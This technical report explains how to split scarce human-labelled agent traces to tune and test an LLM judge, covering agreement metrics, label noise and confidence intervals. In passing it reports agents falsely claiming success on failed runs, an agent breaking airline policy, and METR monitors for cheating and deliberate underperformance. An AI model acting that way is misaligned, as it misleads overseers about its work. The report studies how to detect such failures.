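# Splitting scarce human-labelled agent traces to calibrate and test an LLM judge

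## What a judge is, and what splitting the labels protects against

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to search the web, run code or change a customer's booking. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. A trace is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and final output (many papers write "transcript" or "trajectory"). An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the trace and returns a verdict on one criterion stated in its prompt. In this report, the verdict is pass or fail. Teams use judges because a heavily used agent produces far more traces than anyone can read.

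Judges make mistakes too, so a team collects human verdicts on some traces, compares the judge's verdicts with them, and changes the judge until the two mostly agree. The team then uses the same small set of human labels to measure how good the judge is, but labels that have already helped to improve the judge tend to give it too high a score. The standard protection is to split the labels before the work starts, using some to improve the judge and the rest to test it.

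### What the judge reads, and what a label costs

Software usually stores a trace as nested spans, each covering one operation such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, has emerging conventions for this format, and *Annotrace* (2026) lists several commercial products that record and display traces this way. Traces can be very long. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) annotated 148 traces from web research and software repair, containing 1,987 spans in total, and many exceeded the input limits of the models being tested.

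A single verdict on a whole trace leaves out much of what happened in it. An agent can take a faulty step and still answer correctly, in which case the trace is labelled a success. It can also take sound steps and answer incorrectly. In Mabrouk's workshop *Judge the Judge* (2026), an airline support agent cancels a reservation without first checking that the booking qualifies. The tool call works and the customer gets the cancellation, but the agent has broken the airline's policy. That trace passes if the criterion is completing the customer's request and fails if it is following the policy, so the criterion has to be narrow and written down.

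Human labels are scarce because people take a long time to read and label each trace. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts labelled 289 runs, which took about 346 hours in total. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a hand-crafted run, with an average of 33 steps, and about 14 minutes on an automatically generated run, with an average of 8. Deshpande and colleagues report 30 to 40 minutes per trace for a first reading, and 110 to 120 minutes with verification included. At $20 an hour, *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that the verified labels cost about $38 a trace. It estimates about $9 a trace for another public set, where experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 traces.

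Most of those annotators were looking for the exact step that went wrong, which takes longer than giving a single pass or fail. But good pass-or-fail labels also take a lot of time. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent roughly 800 human hours labelling 1,019 runs of agents that operate computers, or about 47 minutes per run. Three people labelled each run, two senior reviewers settled disagreements, and the hard cases went through a further round of checks.

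Public sets are correspondingly small. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers 931 labelled runs of phone-operating agents. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is much larger, with 10,919 transcripts, but people reviewed only 2,690 of them, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects about 6% of the remaining labels to be wrong. Teams checking a judge for their own project often have far fewer labels. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used 100 trajectories, and one of the agreement figures in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) is based on 42 subgoals from 10 conversations.

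### How well judges agree with the reference in 2026

The best judges agree with humans on about nine in ten whole-trace verdicts. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7% agreement. Its agreement fell to 69.7% on 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Wang and colleagues got 90.9% from their best combination of method and model. Pairs of their human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion, so there may be little room for judges to improve on their data.

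Agreement is higher when the judge answers narrower questions. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) splits each task into small rubric items and reports 96% agreement over 941 decisions, and *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7% with a similar method. Neither figure is much help in predicting how well a judge would do when giving one verdict for a whole trace. The 941 decisions also come from only 50 tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than 941 decisions from separate tasks would.

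In *AgentJudgeBench*, the most systematic study of judges of tool-calling, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) generated 3,808 synthetic records, each with a user request, a set of tools and a known correct sequence of calls. They wrote the requests at three levels of difficulty. Five models attempted the tasks, and six judges then gave every attempt a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects: choice of tools, structure of the parameters, order of the calls and coverage of the request. A rule-based program scored the same attempts. Alignment is one minus the distance between the judge's score and the program's, averaged over the four aspects.

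Judges that could not see the correct answer reached alignment as high as 95.7% on easy requests. According to the paper's summary, judges of all sizes converged on 77–82% on hard requests, although single pairings of judge and agent ranged from 69.0% to 84.6%. Alignment differs from pass/fail accuracy because a judge that is half a point off still earns half the credit. A program, not a human, produced the reference scores. When one annotator checked 120 hard records, the program and the annotator agreed on 92.7% of scores overall but only 82.5% on parameter structure, because the program penalised harmless extra parameters that the annotator accepted.

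### Calibration, and one confusion matrix

Calibration here means changing a judge's prompt, examples or threshold so that its verdicts agree with human labels. Mabrouk uses the word in this sense and distinguishes it from the statistical one, in which a judge is calibrated if, among the traces to which it gives an 80% chance of passing, 80% do pass. If 80% of all traces pass, a judge that always answers "80%" is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense but cannot tell a good trace from a bad one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses the word in a third sense, calling human labels a calibration set when they are used to correct statistics computed from a judge's scores.

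Agreement itself has several measures, and an invented example will help to keep them apart. Suppose an online shop runs a support agent and wants a judge for one criterion, whether the agent kept to the refund policy. The shop has 75 test tasks and ran the agent four times on each, which gives 300 traces. Human reviewers passed 240 and failed 60. A first judge produces this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
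|---|---|---|---|
| Human passed | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Human failed | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 234 | 66 | 300 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of traces on which the judge and the human agree, here (216 + 42) / 300 = 86%. With pass as the positive class, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of human-passed traces that the judge also passes, 216 / 240 = 0.90. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of human-failed traces that the judge also fails, 42 / 60 = 0.70.

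Cohen's kappa asks how much of the agreement goes beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.86, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The human pass rate is 0.80 and the judge's is 0.78, so $p_e$ = 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.668, and kappa is 0.58. Verma and colleagues call values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and higher values substantial.

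We can compare this judge with two others. The lenient one passes 234 of the 240 good traces but catches only 24 of the 60 bad ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 86% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| A lenient judge | 86% | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| A judge that passes everything | 80% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The judge in the bottom row passes every trace without reading it, and is still 80% accurate because humans passed 80% of them. The lenient judge is as accurate as the better one but misses twice as many policy violations (36 against 18). If the judge is meant to find bad runs, TNR is the first number to check, because accuracy can be high even when TNR is low.

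This happens in practice. Sun and colleagues built their hard subset with about 30% successes and 70% failures, and their best judge scored 69.7%, about the same as a judge that always answered "fail" would. Mabrouk initially prompted the judge to assume compliance, and it scored 61% on data drawn from a collection in which about 62% of traces comply. Judges also usually err by being too lenient. Across all the judges Sun and colleagues tested, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes three to one, apparently because the judges rely on the agent's account of what it did, and agents often confidently claim success at the end of a failed run.

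Kappa is zero for a judge that always gives the same verdict, but it also depends on the share of traces that pass. For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70, kappa drops from 0.58 to 0.34 when the share of passing traces rises from 80% to 95%. This makes kappas from collections with different pass rates hard to compare, so it is safer to report TPR and TNR as well.

Some sources treat fail as the positive class, which swaps TPR and TNR. METR wants to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance, so it counts bad behaviour as positive. It reports that its best monitors catch 80–90% of bad runs at a false positive rate of 5%, which in the terms used here is a TNR of 0.80 to 0.90 at a TPR of 0.95. Wang and colleagues count success as positive. Sun and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting "success recall" and "fail recall", which correspond to TPR and TNR. "Recall" alone could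 mean either, and for the shop's first judge it would be 0.90 under one convention and 0.70 under the other.

### Six uses for the same labels

The shop's 300 labels look like plenty until one lists what they are for.

| Use of a label | Where it belongs | What it does to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example in the prompt | Training set | The judge reads the trace and its verdict |
| Feedback to whoever, or whatever, rewrites the prompt | Training set | An error turns into a new rule |
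| Choice among versions of the judge | Development set | The version that suits these traces survives |
| Choice of threshold | Development set | The cut-off moves to suit these traces |
| Final score | Test set | Nothing |
| Correction of figures from production | Test set, once the judge is final | Nothing |

The training set holds labelled traces whose content may go into the judge's prompt or be shown to the person or program that rewrites it. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for example, the rubric for each behaviour contains worked examples from spot-checked runs, so those runs can no longer be used to test the rubric. The feedback used to rewrite a prompt can include more than a verdict. Mabrouk used GEPA, a prompt optimiser that proposes new prompts, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the better ones. He gave it the trace, the judge's verdict and reasoning,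 the reference verdict and a written explanation of the reference verdict. He argues that without the explanation, the optimiser would have to guess the airline's rules from a list of passes and fails.

The development set is used only to compare versions of the judge, choose among them and set thresholds. A judge that returns a score between 0 and 1 needs a cut-off, and somebody has to pick it by looking at labelled traces, as METR's fixed 5% false positive rate implies. The test set stays unopened until there is one final version. "Validation set" is commonly used for either set, so a reader who sees the term has to check whether anyone used those traces to choose a prompt.

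The final score should come from labels that haven't been used for anything else, because a judge can score well on traces that shaped its prompt and still fail on new ones. In an extreme case, a prompt quotes the shop's 60 failed traces in full and instructs the judge to fail exactly those and pass anything else. The judge scores 100% on the 300 labelled traces, with a perfect TPR, TNR and kappa. On next week's traces it passes everything, so its TNR is zero. No one would write that prompt deliberately, but every rule that someone adds after reading a failed trace is a small step towards it. Some of those rules state the refund policy and will work on new traces. Others describe a detail that happened to appear in one conversation, and the two kinds look the same on the traces that prompted them.

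The development set leaks in a weaker way. Nobody copies its contents into the prompt, but picking the best of many versions favours whichever one happened to suit those traces, so the chosen version's score is slightly too high. Overfitting is an improvement that is larger on the tuning traces than on new ones. Leakage is any route by which information about the test traces or their labels reaches the judge before the final measurement. Arawjo finds that systems built around LLM judges rarely separate the labels used to align the judge from those used to validate it.

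A few points of false improvement matter because true improvements are often only a few points. Of the settings Verma and colleagues tried, replacing a free-form prompt with a structured rubric had the largest effect. It added 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent. For a second pairing, it added 3.9 points on easy requests and subtracted 0.8 on hard ones. Judges are also noisy. When Sun and colleagues ran a judge twice on each input, with some randomness in its sampling, 6–9% of the verdicts flipped.

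Splitting leaves fewer of the shop's 60 fails in each set. If the test set gets a third of the traces, it holds about 20 fails, and one changed verdict on a fail moves TNR by five points. The four runs of each task limit the split further. They form a group, a set of traces that share a source and have to stay on the same side of any split, so the shop has to divide 75 tasks rather than individual traces.

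## Labelling the traces before they are split

The shop's 300 labels are useful only if labellers judged every trace by the same criterion, which often doesn't happen when labels are collected in a hurry. A good order is to read a sample of traces, settle on one pass-or-fail criterion, write the labelling rule, label all the traces under that rule, and only then split them. If the split comes last, labellers can't know which traces will be in the test set, so they can't treat those traces differently.

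### Settling the rule

People need to read traces first because they can't fully state their standard in advance. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known names in tweets. Five changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

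Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Their sessions were short and the outputs were only a few lines long, but a labeller reading a long agent trace has even more chances to find something the rule doesn't cover. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool, based on the same observation, that has users work out their criteria from examples.

Suppose the shop's rule forbids refunds after 30 days, and some agents offer a voucher instead. The labeller fails these traces at first, then decides after 100 traces that vouchers are acceptable. If 12 of the first 100 traces contain a voucher, 12 of the 300 labels now contradict the revised rule, and a judge that applies that rule perfectly loses four percentage points of agreement across the full set. If any of those labels reach the test set, the shop will partly be testing the judge against a standard it has dropped. The shop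 therefore has to redo every label the change could affect before it splits the traces, which is easier if each label records the version of the rule behind it. Labellers also need permission to change their minds. One of Shankar's participants twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Practice alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate, and they kept confusing one criterion with another. Three of Shankar's participants struggled to keep all their criteria in mind while giving a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Labelling one criterion at a time, with the written rule in view, is safer.

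The rule should also cover traces to which the criterion doesn't apply. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which checks whether agents obey particular constraints, has labellers decide first whether the relevant situation arose, then whether the agent passed. A trace in which no customer mentions a refund gives the shop little evidence about whether the agent follows its refund policy. Counting it as a pass would add an easy trace and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

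Before running their judge, the *Skill Coverage* researchers had two people label the same sample independently to check whether the rule led them to the same verdicts. *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide by the evaluation software company Arize, suggests 30 to 50 examples for this stage, with several people labelling each. The team revises the rule after each round and locks the test set once the rule is stable. These early traces belong in the training set because they shaped a rule that will probably go into the judge's prompt.

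Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because they depend on the outputs, and a new model can change the outputs. A team can still freeze its criteria for one round of measurement. If it changes them later, it has to relabel the affected traces and measure again.

### Hiding the judge's verdict and the model's name

In blind labelling, the labeller sees neither the judge's verdict nor the name of the model that ran the agent. People who see a plausible answer before giving their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the labeller anchors on the judge's verdict, the test will overstate the judge's accuracy.

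Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this effect can be. Crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines, with five people on each excerpt, and the reference kept the tags that at least three of the five chose. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 against tags from people working alone (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the right tags and avoiding wrong ones). The same GPT-4 output scored 0.79 against tags from other crowdworkers who saw its suggestions as they worked. The suggestions didn't make them any faster. Tagging conversations is subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less influenced by suggestions, so the effect on an expert checking a refund policy could be much smaller.

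In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored videos from 1 to 5 without AI help. The judge's average error was 0.85 points against their consensus, but only 0.55 against a second reference, which a researcher settled after reading the judge's comments alongside the human scores. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because the comments could have drawn attention to real flaws. The two references also combined the scores differently, so nobody can tell afterwards how much each cause contributed. Dong and colleagues treat the comparison with the unaided consensus as the main one.

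In *RITE* (2026), three people labelled each of 100 runs of e-commerce agents. The software locked their labels before revealing the judge's verdicts and reasons, so the judge couldn't influence those labels. The judge's verdict on whether the agent had solved the task matched the majority label on 76 of the 100 runs. After the reveal, 84% of the 300 individual responses endorsed the judge's verdict. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first uses majority labels and the second uses individual responses, but a team that had collected only the second would have reported a higher figure for the judge.

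Other studies from 2026 kept the verdicts hidden throughout. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), Kochelka, Papáček and their co-authors used a judge's first scores to choose a balanced sample, then hid those scores and the model names from the labellers. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) also hid the judge's reasoning and shuffled its 400 items so that labellers could infer nothing from their order. Hiding the model's name matters because labellers may read a trace more charitably if they know a strong model produced it. Trace software often records the name with each model call, so the team should remove it from what the labellers see.

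Labellers should otherwise have the same information as the judge. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the three experts received the judge's instructions, the completion criteria and the record of changes to the database, but not the judge's verdicts. If the shop's labellers could look up order dates that the judge never saw, some of the judge's apparent mistakes would be due only to missing information.

### What a written reason adds

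A bare "fail" doesn't show which part of the policy the agent broke, so labellers should add a sentence that names the step and the part of the rule, such as "Step 7 refunds an order from 45 days ago, and the limit is 30." These written reasons help to catch labelling mistakes. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators sometimes gave good marks together with negative comments, and a mismatch like that is an easy way to spot a label that needs rechecking. Reasons also make it easier to find the labels that a rule change affects.

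They can also show whether a judge reaches its verdicts in the right way. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had people and a judge score 50 scenarios and select the listed criteria that supported each score. The scores correlated strongly (0.84), but the judge selected only 63% of the pass criteria that most of the people selected, and 24% of its own selections didn't match theirs. A judge that relies on different evidence than the labellers do may stop agreeing with them when the traces change.

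The same reasons are useful for improving a prompt. But a reason reveals its trace's label and the agent's mistake, so the team may use only the reasons for training traces. Labellers write reasons for every trace because nobody knows yet which traces will be used for training. When the team splits the traces, it blocks access to the reasons for the development and test traces.

### How wrong labels limit the score

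Careful labellers still make mistakes. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong and $a$ the judge's true accuracy, and assume that the labellers' mistakes and the judge's are independent. With only two possible verdicts, the judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If the judge is right on 95% of traces and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%.

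| True accuracy | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |

Wrong labels also shrink the gap between two judges. At 10%, a true difference of five points shows up as four.

The damage to TNR can be much worse. Suppose 240 of the shop's 300 traces truly comply and 60 don't, and labellers get 10% of each kind wrong. They correctly fail 54 bad traces and wrongly fail 24 good ones. A perfect judge would fail only 54 of those 78 traces, so its measured TNR would be 0.69, but its measured TPR would still be 0.97. When fails are rare, even a few wrongly failed traces make up a large share of the traces labelled as fails.

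Agreement between labellers gives a rough idea of $e$. Two people who each make independent mistakes at rate $e$ agree on a share $(1-e)^2 + e^2$ of traces. The 88.4% pairwise agreement that Wang and colleagues report would therefore mean that each person mislabelled about 6% of traces.

An LLM judge can agree with human labels more often than the labellers agree with each other. If each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, two of them agree on 82% of traces, but a perfect judge agrees with either one on 90% and with the majority of three on about 97%. This supports Arize's guide, which treats human agreement as a baseline that a judge can beat, over *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which calls it the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective rubrics. The limit depends on how accurate the final labels are, and several people can together produce more accurate labels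 than any one of them could alone.

In practice, the independence assumption often fails, because labellers and judges find the same traces hard and an agent's confident claim of success can fool both. If the judge is right on 95% of traces and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured score could be as high as 95% if all its mistakes fell on wrongly labelled traces, or as low as 85% if none did. People can also apply a different standard from the judge. In *RITE*, 22 of the 24 disagreements were runs that the human majority passed and the judge failed. Some labellers seem to have accepted broadly responsive answers, while the judge required support for every important claim. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't remove this difference, but a clearer rule might.

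### Where to spend a second labeller

If the shop can afford second labels for only some traces, it should start with the test set, because a wrong label there directly affects the reported score. The second labeller should be someone who won't edit the judge's prompt, and should label the traces without seeing the first labels and before the judge runs on them. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), reviewers made their own annotations before seeing the first annotator's, and the researchers compared the two to measure reliability. If second labels for the whole test set cost too much, labelling a random sample of it still gives an estimate of $e$.

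Any remaining money is best spent on checking the labels of training traces where the judge and the label disagree. In the example where the judge is 95% accurate and 10% of labels are wrong, about two-thirds of the disagreements are the labeller's mistake, and each one could teach the judge a false rule. Development traces need more care, because checking only one version's disagreements would favour that version over the others.

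With two labellers and two possible verdicts, every disagreement is a tie. Wang's annotators settled theirs by discussion. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had three annotators label each customer-service conversation and sent conversations with high disagreement to a fourth, senior annotator instead of taking a majority vote. For the shop, a third person could decide after reading the rule and both labellers' reasons, without seeing the judge's verdict. Keeping the original votes, as Arize recommends, would let the shop report the judge's score separately on the traces where people disagreed. If the same dispute keeps recurring, the rule is unclear, and the shop should fix it and redo the affected labels.

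Rechecking only the test traces on which the judge and the labels disagree can only raise the judge's measured accuracy. Any label that changes turns a miss into a hit, and mistakes that the labeller and judge share are never rechecked. Suppose all 300 traces in the shop's first table were test traces. The judge disagreed with the labels on 42 of them and agreed on 258, for an accuracy of 86%. Someone who relabelled the 42 by tossing a coin would change about 21 labels and raise that accuracy to 93%.

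A perfect relabeller would do less harm. If the original mistakes were independent and 10% of labels were wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 95% would have a measured accuracy of 95.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would have a measured accuracy of 82%. But a relabeller who knows that the judge disagreed with the original labels on these traces may be too ready to side with the judge.

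Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) avoided this bias in *Damage Predicts Recovery*. They had two judges grade 3,000 answers to financial questions, and the judges disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 of the answers the judges agreed on, without seeing the verdicts or which model had produced each answer. Each labelled answer from the agreed group was then given a weight of about eleven, because the 252 sampled represented 2,748.

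The shop could shuffle its 42 disagreements with 42 randomly chosen agreements and have someone relabel all 84 blind. Each sampled agreement would count about six times, so finding one where the judge and the original label were both wrong would lower the judge's estimated accuracy by two points. The estimate would therefore be rough, but the method wouldn't favour the judge.

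## How many parts, and how many traces in each

The shop has 300 labels to divide, 240 passes and 60 fails, all following one written rule. Some experts put a fifth of the labels or less into training, while others put half or four-fifths there, mostly because they use the same names for parts that do different jobs. The ratio also matters less than the number of fails in the test set.

### What the published ratios divide

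Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a course on evaluating AI products, and in their guide on hamel.dev, *AI Evals*, they recommend 100 to 200 labels for each kind of failure. They put 10–20% into training, 40–45% into development and 40–45% into a test set that the team uses once, at the end. The training set can be small because it only supplies worked examples for the judge's prompt. The development set also serves as training data, and most of the learning happens there, as the team runs the judge, reads the traces it got wrong and rewrites the prompt.

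The developers of DSPy, a framework for building programs from language model calls and tuning their prompts, suggest using 20% of the data for training and 80% for validation with prompt optimisers. They note that people often do the opposite when training neural networks. They don't explain the choice, but a likely reason is that an optimiser can draft many prompts from a few examples and then needs many examples to tell which prompt is best. The 20/80 ratio covers only the tuning data. They also recommend a separate test set but don't give its size. DSPy's *Tutorial* on using GEPA to protect private data uses three nearly equal parts, with 225 training, 225 development and 214 test examples.

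GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends almost the reverse, with 80% training and 20% validation above 200 examples, and 50/50 below. GEPA has a language model read what went wrong on small batches of training examples and propose a new prompt, so a larger training set shows the model more kinds of mistake. According to *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), GEPA keeps a prompt if it beats the others on at least one validation example. If the validation set contains no voucher disputes, a prompt that handles them well gets no credit for it.

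The GEPA team's ratio leaves out a final test set. A team that follows it has only a validation score to report, which is too high because GEPA used it to pick the prompt. For the same reason, *BT-APE* (2026), a prompt optimiser for classifying software requirements, scores its final prompt once on examples it never used during optimisation.

| Rule | Traces read to rewrite the prompt | Traces used only to choose | Final test set |
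|---|---|---|---|
| Husain and Shankar | 55–60% | None | 40–45% |
| DSPy | 20% of the tuning data | 80% of the tuning data | Yes, size not given |
| GEPA, more than 200 examples | 80% | 20% | None |
| GEPA, fewer than 200 examples | 50% | 50% | None |

If the shop first sets aside 120 traces for testing, 180 remain. DSPy's ratio divides them into 36 and 144, and GEPA's into 90 and 90. If the shop forgot the test set and applied GEPA's ratio to all 300, it would get 240 and 60, with about 12 fails for validation and none for testing. Relying on the defaults could be even worse because, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, the optimiser also uses the training set for validation if the user doesn't supply a validation set.

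A large validation set also uses up computing budget. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA had a budget of 240 scored runs and a validation set of 24 tasks, so it could make at most ten full validation passes. With 144 validation traces, the same budget would allow only one full pass.

That study used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing. In other recent work, the test set is also the largest part. *VeRO* (2026), which had agents improve other agents, divided one set of tasks into 59, 60 and 486. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used 150 examples for training, 100 for validation and 250 or 500 for testing. These studies could use large test sets because they scored the results automatically. A team that pays people to read traces can copy the small tuning sets, but has to make do with a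 much smaller test set.

### Why the rarer class sets the precision

Suppose the shop splits its labels 20/40/40 and keeps the same share of fails in each part. The test set then holds 96 passes and 24 fails. The final judge passes 90 of the 96 and fails 20 of the 24, so its TPR is 94% and its TNR is 83%. With only 24 fails, chance has a large effect on the TNR.

A 95% confidence interval shows how large. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If the judge is right on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ traces, the interval contains every true rate $p$ for which that result would be within 1.96 standard errors of $p$:

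$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for $p$, with $z = 1.96$, gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the judge catches 20 of 24 fails, the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 93%, and if it catches 90 of 96, the interval runs from 87% to 97%. At the bottom of the first range, the judge misses more than a third of policy violations, and at the top it misses about one in fourteen. The usual textbook interval puts $\hat p$ under the square root in place of $p$, and it breaks down when $\hat p$ is near 0 or 1. For a judge that caught all 24 fails, it would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 86% to 100%.

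| Labelled traces of one class | Interval if the judge gets 80% right | Width in points | Interval if it gets all of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 45 | 72–100% |
| 25 | 61–91% | 30 | 87–100% |
| 50 | 67–89% | 22 | 93–100% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 16 | 96–100% |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many traces of the class being measured. A thousand more passing traces would not narrow the shop's TNR interval. Another 24 fails would narrow it to 70–91% if the judge caught them at the same rate, but if 20% of traces fail, the shop would have to label about 120 more random traces to find them. These intervals are still too narrow because they assume that the traces are independent, and the shop's 120 test traces come from only 30 tasks.

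Husain's instructions for coding agents, which SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator* reproduces, set a target of more than 90% for both TPR and TNR and a minimum of 80%. They suggest about 100 labels, half of them fails, which puts about 20 fails in the test set. If a judge catches 18 of those 20, its measured TNR is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the team can't tell whether the judge meets even the 80% minimum.

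The instructions specify 30 to 50 traces of each class across the development and test sets combined. The hamel.dev guide gives the same range for each set separately, which comes to roughly 130 to 250 labels in total. The guide's version is safer to follow. The guide treats a detected error as the positive class, so its TPR is the TNR used here.

### Stratifying, and adding fails on purpose

A random split can make the shortage of fails worse. If the shop drew 120 of its 300 traces at random, the test set would usually contain between 17 and 31 fails. Stratifying by label, which means splitting the passes and fails separately in the same proportions and then combining them, removes this variation. Husain's instructions include code that does this with 15% training, 45% development and 40% test, but it shuffles individual traces and would scatter the four runs of one task across the parts.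 The shop has to assign whole tasks to each part and keep the share of fails as even as it can.

Stratifying can't help if there are too few fails. If only 5% of traces break the refund policy, a test set needs 480 random traces to include 24 fails. Looking for fails on purpose, often called enrichment, requires fewer labels. Husain and Shankar suggest searching for signs that tend to accompany the failure, such as a particular sequence of tool calls, repeated retries or an unusually long trace. The shop could search for refunds on orders more than 30 days old.

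The way the shop finds its extra fails affects what TNR measures. If it labels only traces that the current judge has flagged, every fail it adds is one the judge already catches, and TNR rises even though the judge is no better. Husain and Shankar warn that searching with a classifier favours the kinds of problems it already detects, and they advise including some random traces in every batch. The shop should record how it found each trace so that it can compare TNR on randomly sampled fails with TNR on those it searched for. A large gap would mean that the search found easier or harder violations than customers usually meet.

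Even when the fails are representative, several common measures no longer describe the judge's performance in production. One example is the precision of a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, where precision is the share of its fail verdicts that are correct.

| Share of fails | Accuracy | Precision of a fail verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 85% | 89% | 0.70 |
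| 20% | 88% | 67% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 90% | 30% | 0.39 |

The judge is the same in every row. A team that tests it on a balanced set might expect nine out of ten alarms to be real, but if the team deploys it where 5% of traces fail, only three out of ten would be. TPR and TNR stay the same because each is calculated within a single class.

To recover the other measures, the team gives each trace a weight equal to its class's share in production divided by its share in the test set. When half the test set but only 5% of production fails, a fail counts as 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 of a trace and a pass as 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. With $\pi$ as the share of production traces that truly pass, the weighted accuracy and precision are:

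$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{TNR}$$

$$\text{precision of a fail} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\text{TNR}}{(1-\pi)\,\text{TNR} + \pi\,(1-\text{TPR})}$$

To compute weighted kappa, multiply each cell of the confusion matrix by its weight first. These estimates can be unstable. At a 5% fail rate, raising TPR from 0.90 to 0.94 raises the precision of fail verdicts from 30% to 41%, and in a test set with 50 passes, that change in TPR amounts to two traces.

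The team also needs to know $\pi$. It can label a random sample from production, or it can correct the judge's own pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that dates from 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{judge's pass rate} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

If the shop's final judge passes 78% of production traces, the corrected pass rate is (0.78 + 0.833 − 1) / (0.938 + 0.833 − 1), or about 80%. The correction still works on an enriched test set, as long as the judge's TPR and TNR are the same there as in production.

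A balanced test set isn't the best one for this purpose, however. When the judge has already run on a very large number of production traces, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled ones. With $m_P$ labelled passes and $m_F$ labelled fails, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive becomes:

$$\frac{\pi^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_P} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_F}}{(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)^2}$$

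At a pass rate of 80%, the uncertainty in TPR has a weight of 0.64 and the uncertainty in TNR only 0.04. With 96 passes and 24 fails, the shop's corrected pass rate would be accurate to within about 6.3 points. With 60 of each, the margin would grow to 6.8 points, even though the TNR interval would shrink from 64–93% to about 72–91%.

A team that wants to catch violations should therefore add failing traces, while one that mainly reports a monthly pass rate can keep the natural mix. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten traces of each class to estimate both error rates, then using those rates to work out the best mix for the remaining labels.

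### Evidence on dividing a fixed number of labels

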